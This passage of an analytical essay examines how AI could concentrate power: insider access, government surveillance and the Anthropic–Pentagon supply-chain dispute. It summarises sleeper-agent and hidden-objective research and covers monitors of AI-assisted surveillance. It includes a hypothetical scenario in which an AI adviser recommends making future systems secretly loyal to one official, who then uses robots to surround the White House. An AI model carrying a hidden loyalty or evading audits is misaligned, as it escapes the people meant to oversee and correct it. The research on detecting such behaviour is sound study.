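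His third reason is commercial and military pressure. Armies want equipment that behaves predictably, and Barak does not think they will accept wartime systems whose reliability depends on how they interpret moral philosophers. So he expects strong pressure to deploy models that refuse less often in classified work, where a refusal might matter most.

Barak would rather use AI to watch the people in power. An AI monitor can read far more documents than a human inspector, and its operators could let it see more secrets because they can erase its memory afterwards. He wants oversight bodies, the press and ordinary citizens to have strong models too. This avoids giving machines the final say, but someone must still be able to act on what the monitors find. If the army already obeys one man, a report that he has broken the law may have little effect, so this oversight has to be working before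 the loyal systems are in place.

Other proposals bring back the need for human cooperation directly. Forethought recommends that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup, and that orders pass through several officials or need approval from several senior officers. Davidson suggests fitting each robot with systems from two companies, so that one controls it and the other can shut it down. Under either proposal, a plotter would again have to recruit people, any of whom might reveal the plot. But both proposals slow an army down, which a government at war may not tolerate.

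### Anthropic and the US defence department

A dispute in 2026 gave some indication of how a government responds when an AI supplier refuses some uses of its product. The US defence department wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Both reduce the need for human cooperation, since AI surveillance replaces many officials and a fully autonomous weapon replaces a soldier who might refuse to fire.

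The military was already using Claude. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) relays an Al Jazeera report that it was used in the January operation to capture Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. In February Anthropic rejected a demand by defence secretary Pete Hegseth to drop its limits on Claude's use. In March his department designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws, which allowed the department to keep Anthropic's products out of its own work and that of its contractors.

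Anthropic sued over both designations and won one case. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the first designation as unlawful retaliation. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her ruling lets the department choose another supplier, but not punish Anthropic for refusing its terms and criticising it in public.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers manipulation by "any person", while the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an adversary, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority held that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after deployment. The government's evidence, according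 to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would breach its terms of use. The department feared that people might die if the model stopped cooperating during active operations, and the majority found this fear reasonable. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent. Anthropic had since resolved the refusals that the court cited, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

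In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that the court would probably grant the request, because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the California ruling and the Washington designation both stand. A department spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products.

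The dispute was at least as much about a company's terms as about a model's behaviour. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, defended the designation on television on 20 November, complaining that the terms of service ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him saying that Anthropic's refusal "to do the things that we need them to do" made it a risk. He described broader restrictions than the two limits that Anthropic says it insisted on.

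The episode supports Barak's prediction about pressure. The department treated possible refusal as a defect, and a court agreed that it could exclude a supplier on that ground. None of this suggests that anyone in the department wanted AI for a coup, and an army has an ordinary interest in equipment that does not stop working during a battle. A company can still decline to sell, but that does little to restrain a government that can buy from a competitor with fewer conditions. Trained refusal would restrain a head of state only if all the capable suppliers insisted on it, or if the legislature required it before the army came to depend on machines.

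## How insiders and officials could gain exclusive access to the strongest AI

The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic because other companies sold capable models. If one developer pulled far ahead, governments would lose that choice. The few people who run the developer, or who can give it orders, would control AI that nobody else could buy. AI that excels at weapons design, hacking and political strategy is most useful to people plotting to seize power when their opponents lack it. Forethought argues that if everyone had it, different groups could keep each other in check.

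Exclusive access could become dangerous sooner than the loyal armies and ministries described in the previous section, because it does not require anyone to put AI in charge of weapons or public offices. Stead and Hobbs describe how a company or country could build a lead gradually, or gain one rapidly through an intelligence explosion. Someone could also take control almost instantly, they write, by hacking AI systems or by using policy, force or coercion against whoever runs them. Officials are the obvious candidates to seize control this way, since a head of state could commandeer the best AI without having to build it.

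### Why insiders come first

A developer's staff use a new model before the public does. Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Staff may also have access to a less restricted version. Forethought quotes OpenAI as saying that the models it keeps for research lack the safety training of its products and do not refuse unsafe requests.

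Many employees now share this early access because they need it for their work. Forethought expects the group to shrink as models become more dangerous and companies limit which employees can use their full capabilities. Those limits might not apply to the chief executive, who could demand unmonitored use, arguing that it saves time or reduces legal liability. A head of state could make a similar demand in the name of national security. Employees would find it hard to stop either.

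Automation could further shrink the group with access. A company has to give its human researchers good tools, but if AI did the research, the company could dismiss most of them and leave a few executives in charge of the AI workforce. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" about a quarter of its AI research, though under human supervision, so companies are still some way from being able to do this.

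### How much labour a company could command

Forethought estimates how many AI workers one company could run in 2030. It starts from a projection by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, that the largest company will by then have computing power equal to 100 million H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. Each H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second (FLOP/s), of which companies manage to use about 40 percent. The total is

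10^8 × (2 × 10^15) × 0.4 = 8 × 10^22 ≈ 10^23 FLOP/s.

Estimates of the computation in one human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Dividing the company's total by each end of that range gives

10^23 ÷ 10^17 = 10^6

and

10^23 ÷ 10^13 = 10^10,

or between one million and ten billion copies of an AI worker.

The calculation assumes that AI gets as much useful thought out of each operation as a brain does, and that each copy thinks at human speed. It also assigns all the company's chips to running copies, and none to training new models or serving ordinary customers. The brain estimate is the least certain input, since its highest value is 10,000 times its lowest. Forethought thinks the number of copies would be near the top of the range or above it, because recent progress makes the lower brain estimates look more plausible and because AI researchers would probably find ways to run each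 copy with less computing power.

AI workers also need no rest. A year has 8,760 hours, and the average American works about 1,800 of them, so the copies could do the work of roughly 5 million to 50 billion people. About 20 million people work full-time in research and development worldwide. Even at the bottom of the range, one company's leaders would direct the equivalent of a quarter of that workforce. At the top, they would direct about 2,500 times as much labour as the whole workforce provides.

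When two groups use the same model, we can compare how many copies each can run without knowing how much computing power a brain requires. The company has computing power equal to 100 million H100s, so it can run 12.5 million times as many copies as a group with eight. An executive who diverted 1 percent of the company's chips to a private project could still run 125,000 times as many copies as that group. Publishing a model's parameters does not reduce this imbalance. According to Stead and Hobbs, Amazon, Microsoft and Google already control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI.

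This matters more for power concentration than for misuse. A terrorist cell that wants a patient adviser needs only one copy, while a newspaper or legislature would need a great many to keep up with a company's million analysts. But more copies don't always bring proportionally more power, because much of what a plotter wants done has to wait for experiments, factories or other people's permission, and the millionth political strategist probably adds little to the advice of the first hundred.

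### Secret loyalties

Exclusive access to AI that does AI research would also make secret loyalties easier to create. Forethought distinguishes such a loyalty from a hidden trigger, which produces a fixed response to a rare input. A secretly loyal system would have to serve its hidden controller reliably in situations nobody had foreseen.

Senior employees, government officials and foreign spies might want an AI that is secretly loyal to them, but Forethought thinks the leader of an AI company is the most likely to create one. In 2025 it judged that it would be hard to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model, because the technical work would be difficult to hide from colleagues. A leader whose AI workforce obeyed only him would not need to hide the work from human colleagues. Because each generation of AI would help build the next, a loyalty that began in AI used inside the company could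 eventually spread to the systems the company sells to the army.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, the American government merges AI development into a single project in 2030 and appoints a director with broad powers. He gradually replaces its researchers with AI that answers only to him. He comes to fear what Pentagon officials will do with the technology. His AI adviser, which nobody else can consult, recommends making all future systems secretly loyal to him. Outside testers miss the hidden loyalty because no other organisation has AI as capable as his. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, the director orders combat robots to surround the White House. He believes he is preventing something worse, and he did not set out to seize power.

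Experiments can partly answer whether testers could find a secret loyalty. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave well until a particular cue appeared and then to misbehave. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour, and it worked least well on the largest models. Training against examples of the bad behaviour sometimes made the models better at concealing it. These findings are about removal, however, and a buyer who discovers a hidden loyalty can refuse the system without knowing how to repair it.

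Later results on detection were more encouraging. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues found that fairly simple measurements of activity inside such models could predict with high accuracy when they were about to misbehave. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only put questions to the model, did not.

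These experiments tested an easier case than the one that worries Forethought. The models had fairly simple hidden behaviours, and the auditors were about as capable as the people who had trained them. An outside inspector might have much weaker AI than the company it inspects, and the company might withhold its training data, citing safety, national security or trade secrecy. Forethought accepts that detection may not be inherently harder than concealment. If so, much depends on whether inspectors have the access that three of the four teams had. A government can require that access by law, provided that its own leaders want the inspection to succeed.

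### The restricted releases of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too dangerous for general release because it was skilled at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The company gave access only to its staff, a few customers and the members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that would use the model to find and repair weaknesses in important software. The members included Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and the bank JPMorgan Chase.

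Outside evidence supports Anthropic's view that the model was unusually capable. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were among the largest advances in cyber capability since the institute began testing. Epoch AI combined results from about fifteen cybersecurity tests and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits, the code that turns a weakness into an attack.

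OpenAI similarly restricted access within a single product. On 1 September, it said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk under its own safety rules. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. Other customers could use a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

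Both companies therefore gave a few people exclusive access to certain capabilities, but neither release looks like a bid for power. Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with Google, a competitor in AI, and Glasswing's purpose was to strengthen other organisations' defences, which someone planning to seize power by hacking would want to keep weak.

A restriction adopted for security can still help someone who later wants power. A restriction that also binds the people who set it looks more like a precaution than a bid for power. For example, a company might record its chief executive's use of a model and let someone independent read the records, rather than only keeping the public out. It also matters who else gets access, because giving it to rivals and public inspectors disperses power more than giving it to the chief executive's friends. Restrictions meant as a precaution should also loosen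 as defences improve, whereas someone seeking power would keep finding reasons to extend them.

Glasswing looks fairly good by these standards, but Anthropic chose its members by its own criteria. A private company thus decided which banks and technology firms could prepare for a new kind of attack and which would have to wait. That is a limited form of power over others, and a less scrupulous company or government could use the same arrangement to reward its supporters. This doesn't settle whether the danger of misuse justifies such arrangements.

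### How fast others catch up

One objection is that competitors soon catch up. Epoch AI measured how far the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones between 1 January and 28 May 2026, using an index that combines results from many tests. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and calculated the time since the leading model was last not significantly better. The average delay was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to outscore the closed one. In October 2025, Epoch had found an average delay of three months for the period since the start of 2023.

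The lead also changes often. GPT-4 led the index for almost a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. By June 2026, Epoch AI had counted 17 successive leaders since GPT-4. Their median time at the top was about seven weeks, and none lasted 100 days. A chief executive planning a coup around his company's superior AI would have had very little time to carry it out.

The count exaggerates the turnover among companies, because a company's model often replaces another of its own, as when OpenAI's o1 replaced o1-mini and its GPT-5.5 Pro replaced GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch also counts a change of leader when the difference in scores is too small to be statistically significant. On the scores Epoch published with the count, OpenAI models appear to have led from December 2025 until the data ended in June 2026, although an earlier edition put a Google model briefly ahead in February. Rivals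 were close behind throughout.

More recent figures put the open-weight delay in the same range:

| Source and date | What it compares | Delay of open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber capability | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task completed | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |
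| Sebastian Raschka, December 2026 | General capability on the day of release | Roughly 2 to 6 months |

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described its report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The report's figure nevertheless agrees with Epoch's. The last row comes from HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese news summary of a project by the AI engineer Sebastian Raschka. His figures are low partly because he measures the delay on the day an open-weight model comes out, when it is shortest. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 when it was released, but by 3 December, when it was still the best open-weight model, the delay had grown to 93 days.

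Hacking is among the capabilities most useful for seizing power, and the delay may be longer there. The October figure, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. However, AISI found that the cyber delay had shortened from the 6 to 10 months it measured earlier.

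All these figures compare models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may understate the gap, because leading companies do not always release their best models and open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. The first problem is serious here because if a company stopped releasing its best work, the index would show its rivals catching up while they were falling behind.

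A published model may also be too expensive for most people to run. One version of the open-weight Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 specialised chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the best open-weight model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the leading model on a widely used index, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. A rival company or a government can easily get the computing power it needs, but a small newspaper or a local party would have to rent it, perhaps from one of the three companies that own most of it.

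The fast spread of strong AI also helps terrorists. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. The sooner others get AI as strong as the leader's, the less time an executive has with exclusive access and the less time defenders have to prepare for misuse.

### Will the competition last?

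Forethought expects the number of leading developers to fall. The cost of building a frontier model has been rising 2.5-fold each year, while the computing power needed to match a given level of performance falls to a third of what it was the year before. Suppose a leading model costs $1 billion today. If costs follow computing power, a rival could match it next year for about $330 million, but a new leading model would cost $2.5 billion. So fewer companies can afford to build the leading model, even though more can afford to match it a year later.

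Forethought also lists reasons to expect more competition. Its data on the most expensive models includes only four groups before 2020 but more than twenty since. Profits may attract newcomers, and thieves may copy the leading models. Forethought judged these reasons weaker overall than those for concentration. But it published that judgement in April 2025, and the leading companies have kept overtaking one another since.

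A government could end much of this competition by decree. A congressional commission has called for an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, and Forethought thinks officials might merge the leading developers to pool computing power or keep AI from terrorists and rival states. The lead would then stop passing from one company to another, because nearly all the leading developers would belong to one project. Epoch AI finds that every leading model since 2023 came from the United States and that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average. A merged American project would therefore start with a substantial lead over its nearest foreign rival, and no domestic company could check its work.

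### Could a lead of a few months be enough?

The measured delays come from a period when people did most AI research. If AI took over that research and greatly accelerated it, a lead of the same number of months would mean a much larger difference in capability. Forethought cites Davidson's estimate of a 40 percent chance that, in the first four months after AI research is fully automated, better software alone will bring three years' worth of progress at recent rates. If that happened, a developer four months ahead would have an advantage like that of ChatGPT over GPT-2, an early language model that struggled to write a coherent page.

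To see what this implies, let f(t) be the leader's capability at time t, in months of progress at recent rates, and let a rival follow the same path d months later. The difference between them is

f(t) − f(t − d).

Normally, a rival that starts four months after the leader trails by four months' progress. If the leader makes 36 months' progress in its first four months of automated research, the gap grows to 36 months, because the rival is only then starting its own automated research. Suppose the leader then returns to its old rate while the rival makes the same 36 months' progress in four months. The leader has then made 36 + 4 = 40 months' progress and the rival 36, so the gap is back to four. The leader keeps a very large advantage only if its own progress stays fast or it holds the rival back.

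Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe a school of thought that expects whoever first automates AI research to widen even a small lead until no rival can catch up. They quote the AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if there is a rapid intelligence explosion. But the argument holds only if progress keeps accelerating for long enough and rivals can't steal or rediscover the leader's methods. By Davidson's figure, there is a 60 percent chance that those first months bring less than three years' worth of progress.

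Even a temporary advantage could be enough if its owner used it to do something irreversible. Four months is very little time to build factories and a robot army, but it is long enough to break into existing computer systems or to plan a political campaign with better advice than any opponent has. The leader could also extend its advantage. Forethought suggests that the leader might buy up more chips, lobby for restrictions on competitors or sabotage their projects. A company that wanted such restrictions would need the government's help, so a chief executive and a head of state acting together would be more dangerous than either alone.

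Rivals and legislators could respond during those months only if they knew the leader had pulled ahead. When Forethought published its report, no rule required companies to disclose publicly what their internal models could do, although several had voluntarily committed to do so. A company that kept its best model to itself could go through most of an intelligence explosion while its released models seemed only a few weeks ahead of everyone else's.

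## How governments in office could entrench themselves

A government in office has more time to entrench itself than a company with a secret lead in AI, which has to use that lead before its rivals catch up. The government already directs the police and the tax authority, and it can add AI to them one contract at a time, perhaps with an innocent reason for each. Voters could end up with a government they can no longer remove, even if nobody planned a coup. In most countries this would fall well short of extreme power concentration, but it would come much closer in a country that had the strongest AI.

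### A tax office that never objects

Barak gives an everyday example of this danger in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a post on his blog Windows on Theory. He imagines AI agents replacing the staff of the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax authority. The agency's leaders could then investigate their political enemies on a large scale. Human staff might refuse or tell a journalist, but the agents, he writes, "will not leak, whistleblow, or disobey an illegal order". In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* he adds that they would not resign.

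Even agents that refuse illegal orders might take part in a politically motivated audit, because they would lack the context to recognise it. Suppose the tax agency normally audits one taxpayer in 200 but audits one in five of the opposition's donors. Comparing the two rates would reveal the abuse, but an agent that sees only a single file can't make that comparison.

Spying on a whole population used to take many people. In East Germany, 1 percent of the population informed for the Stasi, the secret police, in addition to its full-time staff. Barak thinks AI could take over such work without having Nobel-prize ability, and without robots, because the state already has a monopoly on force. He says current models can already do, or nearly do, much of the IRS's work. If he is right, entrenchment through surveillance needs less new technology than a robot army does.

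A dispute at the real IRS gives some idea of what human objections achieve. In April 2025 two cabinet members signed an agreement to give immigration officials access to undocumented immigrants' tax data. Hussein (2025) reported in *IRS acting commissioner is quitting over deal to share immigrants' tax data* that the agency's acting head, Melanie Krause, had decided to resign over it. According to a Washington Post account relayed by Fortune (2025), the two departments left her out of the drafting and she learned of the signing from Fox News. The agreement went ahead without her, but a judge eventually blocked it. According to Techdirt, a later ruling found that the IRS had broken taxpayer confidentiality law tens of thousands of times in one data transfer, after a check let through requests with "NA NA" in place of an address. The government appealed the order blocking the agreement.

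Even the head of the agency could not stop the deal, so human officials are a weaker check than Barak's example suggests. But the Post's account came from people familiar with the matter, and an agency staffed by AI would have far fewer people who could talk to reporters.

AI could also let governments use information that they collect but never read. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, receives about four million reports of suspicious transactions a year and reads almost none of them, according to Complex Systems' *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*. At half an hour each, reading them all would take two million hours, or a year's work for about 1,100 full-time staff. The US government could afford them, so cost alone does not explain why the reports go unread. AI would make a bigger difference to work that no realistic number of clerks could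 do, such as comparing every report with each person's messages, travel and purchases. The Argument quotes Amodei's prediction that AI could transcribe, interpret and cross-reference information on this scale.

Barak warns that governments can get round limits on surveillance by buying commercial data. He cites work by Lermen and colleagues in which language models identified the people behind anonymous text on a large scale. Tech Policy Press' *The AI State Is a Surveillance State* describes how linking private datasets with government records, including tax data, allows new inferences about what people say and do.

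### Facial recognition and protest in China

There is evidence that AI already helps China's government keep control. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of about three million government purchases. They identified 28,023 contracts between security agencies, such as local police forces, and companies that make facial-recognition AI.

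The researchers first tested whether unrest leads the authorities to buy AI. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below a province) rose by one standard deviation (a common measure of how much a quantity varies), AI purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Something else might have caused both increases, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only the unrest they could predict from local weather and from whether people were protesting elsewhere in China. The effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

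Finding out whether the AI worked was harder, because restive places buy more of it. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at weather that usually brings people out, and asked whether it had less effect where the police already had more AI. Let A be the local stock of police AI and W how strongly conditions favour unrest, both measured in standard deviations from the average. In simplified form the model is

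unrest = b₁A + b₂W + b₃(W × A) + other factors.

A one-unit rise in W then changes unrest by b₂ + b₃A, which they estimated as

0.92 − 0.23A.

The effect was 0.92 with an average stock of AI and 0.69, about a quarter less, with a stock one standard deviation higher. The reduction was about half where the police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras. Cameras without AI made no clear difference.

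AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not have the same effect, which counts against the explanation that well-run places simply have both better technology and fewer protests. Police forces also hired significantly fewer people in the year after buying AI, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. Software had apparently begun to replace some of the people a government relies on to control the streets.

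The state's purchases helped the companies too. Two years after a first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about 49 percent more software, including products for commercial customers. The paper concludes that autocracy and AI innovation can strengthen each other. A ruler may therefore be able to use AI for repression without weakening the technology industry.

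The size of the effect on unrest is uncertain. In the simplest version of the analysis, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of police AI alone ranges from almost no reduction in unrest to a reduction of about half, though the intervals in versions with more controls exclude zero. The unrest data come from news reports, which the state can censor, but the results were similar for more and less sensitive events. Beraja and colleagues also say they are not claiming that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

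The study offers little evidence about how a democracy might become a dictatorship, because voters already could not remove the Chinese government. The main threat to an elected government is losing an election, and the study does not measure whether AI makes that less likely.

In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems from democracies and autocracies, including number-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and a policing platform in China, at ten stages from conception to current use. They found features that enable authoritarian practices in both kinds of regime, though in different combinations, where they had expected the features to differ greatly. Authorities pooled administrative data for law enforcement, regulation had gaps, and users ignored rules meant to keep humans in charge. Central systems run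 by security agencies often escaped formal oversight. In more fragmented systems, responsibility was spread over so many organisations that it was hard to hold any of them to account.

This is evidence that democracies own some of the necessary tools and sometimes supervise them badly, but not that an elected government has used them to stay in power. Sania and colleagues chose surveillance, predictive-policing and information-control systems that had enough public documentation in English, so their six cases can't show how common the problems are. The study describes how each system works but doesn't measure its effect on political competition.

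### When the state no longer needs its citizens' work

A government that watches its citizens closely may still want them to be healthy and educated, because its revenue depends on what they earn. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI could remove this incentive. In their account, powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people generate taxes or profits and can threaten the organisations' power by voting or rebelling.

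We can write the argument as an inequality. Let k be the cost of a child's schooling, w the extra income the child will earn as a result, t the tax rate, and v the value to the government of the family's political support. An entirely selfish government pays for the school if

tw + v > k.

Suppose schooling a child costs the government $100,000 and raises the child's lifetime income by $500,000, which is taxed at 30 percent. The government collects an extra $150,000 in tax, so it gains by paying for schooling even if it places no other value on it. If AI does all the work, schooling no longer raises income, and the government pays only if it values schooling at more than $100,000 for other reasons. Parents may want human teachers as much as before, but the government no longer has a financial reason to employ them.

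Like Forethought, Drago and Laine compare AI with oil. Countries rich in oil or minerals tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern called the "resource curse". A government funded by oil has little to gain from a skilled population, and people with little money find it hard to make demands. Drago and Laine expect the "intelligence curse" caused by AI to be worse. Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries because oil runs out, but AI does not run out. An oil state also needs human soldiers and officials, whom AI might replace.

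But oil states have differed widely in how they treat their people. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar resource income per person, and each was ruled by one man for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. In the notation above, v was high in Oman. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a ruler with advanced AI, who could spot most plots early and put down a revolt with drones. Surveillance would then make people's loss of economic value more dangerous, because it would lower v after automation had removed w.

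Norway is a more hopeful case. It gets about 30 percent of state revenue from oil, close to the share that the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets from mining, yet Norwegians are among the richest people in the world and most Congolese are very poor. Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with relatively high levels of democracy did not. Drago and Laine conclude that democracy is probably necessary for breaking the intelligence curse.

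They suggest watching the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes, where a large rise driven by AI companies would be a warning sign. In 2022 that share was 11.5 percent in the average OECD country. A rise would show that a country had become dependent on AI revenue, but not how its government would behave, since Norway and Congo have similar shares and opposite outcomes.

The oil analogy is therefore less gloomy for established democracies than the word "curse" implies, but it is an imperfect guide to AI. Norway's institutions ran on human officials throughout its oil boom, so its history doesn't show how a democracy copes when machines replace them. And an oilfield keeps producing even if its owner does little, whereas an AI company has to keep improving its models or lose customers to competitors. A government that depended on a few such companies might end up serving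 them, an outcome 80,000 Hours also considers. Power would still be concentrated, but possibly in the companies rather than the president.

### What citizens can see

Almost everyone would lose from these changes, so they would have reason to resist if they noticed in time. 80,000 Hours uses the term "epistemic interference" for anything that stops people from noticing or coordinating, and considers it the least studied route to extreme power concentration.

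Some of the interference would be deliberate. Officials can easily keep their use of AI secret by classifying it. Barak points out that the public might never have heard about overreach by the National Security Agency (NSA) without Snowden's leaks. People with the best AI could also use it to lobby. 80,000 Hours imagines a campaign tailored to each member of Congress that offers money and superhuman help with re-election.

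Other causes do not require anyone to plot. If AI progress is very fast, perhaps only those with the best systems will be able to follow what is happening. People may come to rely on AI systems whose advice favours the companies that built them, either by design or because nobody checked how training had shaped it.

A scenario from 80,000 Hours combines these. The American government puts all AI development under a secret council of officials and company executives. By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger between the two leading companies, but the council's economic models predict that this would lead to collapse and a Chinese victory, and the proposal goes no further. The council's AI is subtly working for one of the companies. Most citizens who ask their AI advisers about the merger are using weaker versions of the same companies'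 models, which defend it. The public still has elections and a press, but most of what people read passes through systems the executives control.

This only works if citizens have nowhere else to ask. If they could also consult open-weight models or models from several independent companies, conflicting answers would at least show them that the merger was controversial. It is also unclear whether people are easy to manipulate, and 80,000 Hours doubts that epistemic interference could produce extreme concentration by itself.

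### Voters, courts and legislatures

The economic part of the argument is the fear of a "permanent underclass" whose work is worth nothing, though many economists doubt that this will happen. Barak's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* argues that this scenario "is not tenable" while democracy survives. Neither main American party has many principled believers in completely free markets, and voters of both dislike or fear AI. If it caused most of them economic pain, the government would have to respond.

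Most retired people no longer earn wages, yet democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care, partly because they vote. In the inequality above, v can therefore stay high when w is zero. This is a strong reply to the intelligence curse but a weaker one to the example of the tax agents, because a government can pay generous benefits and still use the tax office against its opponents. Barak makes his claim conditional on democracy surviving, and he says there is good reason to worry about whether it will.

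Judges and legislators also have selfish reasons to resist a president who tries to escape their control, since he would be taking some of their power. Legislators from his own party may not resist if their careers depend on him. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Anthropic Deadlock Demands Thorough Checks on AI Use* (2026) urged Congress to set limits on government AI regardless of who is president. Members of the ruling party have some reason to agree, because the same limits would bind the other party if it won a later election.

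Legislators' own use of AI could also affect how much power their party leaders hold. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* argues that legislators who use AI mainly to turn their leaders' wishes into law give those leaders more power, while those who use it to hear from more constituents and draft their own policy strengthen their own position.

Barak's proposal that AI should monitor the powerful looks most promising against large-scale abuse. In 2026 OpenAI, where he works, signed a contract with the US defence department that rules out using its models for mass surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using bought data. For now the company will not work with the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA. In his Windows on Theory post, Barak says the real test will be the safeguards OpenAI builds, and that these need not be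 perfect because mass surveillance by definition involves many acts.

Suppose a monitor has only a 1 percent chance of noticing any one improper search. If an agency makes 300 such searches, the chance that the monitor notices at least one is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95.

If the agency searches only 20 people, the chance that the monitor catches at least one search is about 0.18. Twenty may be enough when they are the leading opposition politicians, judges and editors, so the monitor protects the public better than it protects the people most able to resist. The calculation assumes that the monitor catches or misses each search independently. If it routinely overlooks searches labelled as fraud prevention, for example, it may miss all 300.

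Barak wants AI companies to measure and report the risks of mass surveillance and selective prosecution as they do for biological weapons and cyberattacks. He calls the risks to democracy "no less catastrophic than bioweapons". He thus treats the two dangers as equally severe, without ranking either as the greater risk overall.

### Checks that work at human speed

All these replies depend on the checks acting in time. Barak himself observes that legislatures and courts have adopted AI much more slowly than the executive, and may be unable to restrain a government that works at the speed of AI. Existing law was not written for cheap de-anonymisation or automated decisions about millions of people.

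Courts could be overwhelmed. Imagine that a tax agency opens 1,000 disputed investigations a month and the courts settle 1,000. If AI lets the agency open 10,000 while the courts stay as they are, the backlog after a year is

12 × (10,000 − 1,000) = 108,000 cases,

which would take the courts nine years to clear even if the agency opened no more. But judges do not have to proceed case by case. In the IRS dispute, one order blocked the whole agreement. Such an order can work as fast as any software if the executive obeys it, though it cannot take back what officials have already learned from the data.

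Elections are hard to speed up, and 80,000 Hours warns that very fast AI progress could make them too infrequent to have much influence. If AI produced ten years of change in one, a four-year term would contain forty years' worth, and voters would judge most of it only after it had happened. If progress stays closer to its present rate, voters will have several elections in which to react before AI can run a tax authority.

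Courts and legislatures could use AI to keep up with an executive that uses it. They would need suppliers that the executive does not control, because a hidden bias in a shared model could corrupt both the executive and the institutions that check it. A legislature could also slow the executive down, for instance by requiring a named official to approve every investigation that an AI agent proposes. This would give up some of the savings from automation, and it would work only if the agency kept enough staff to read each proposal before approving it.

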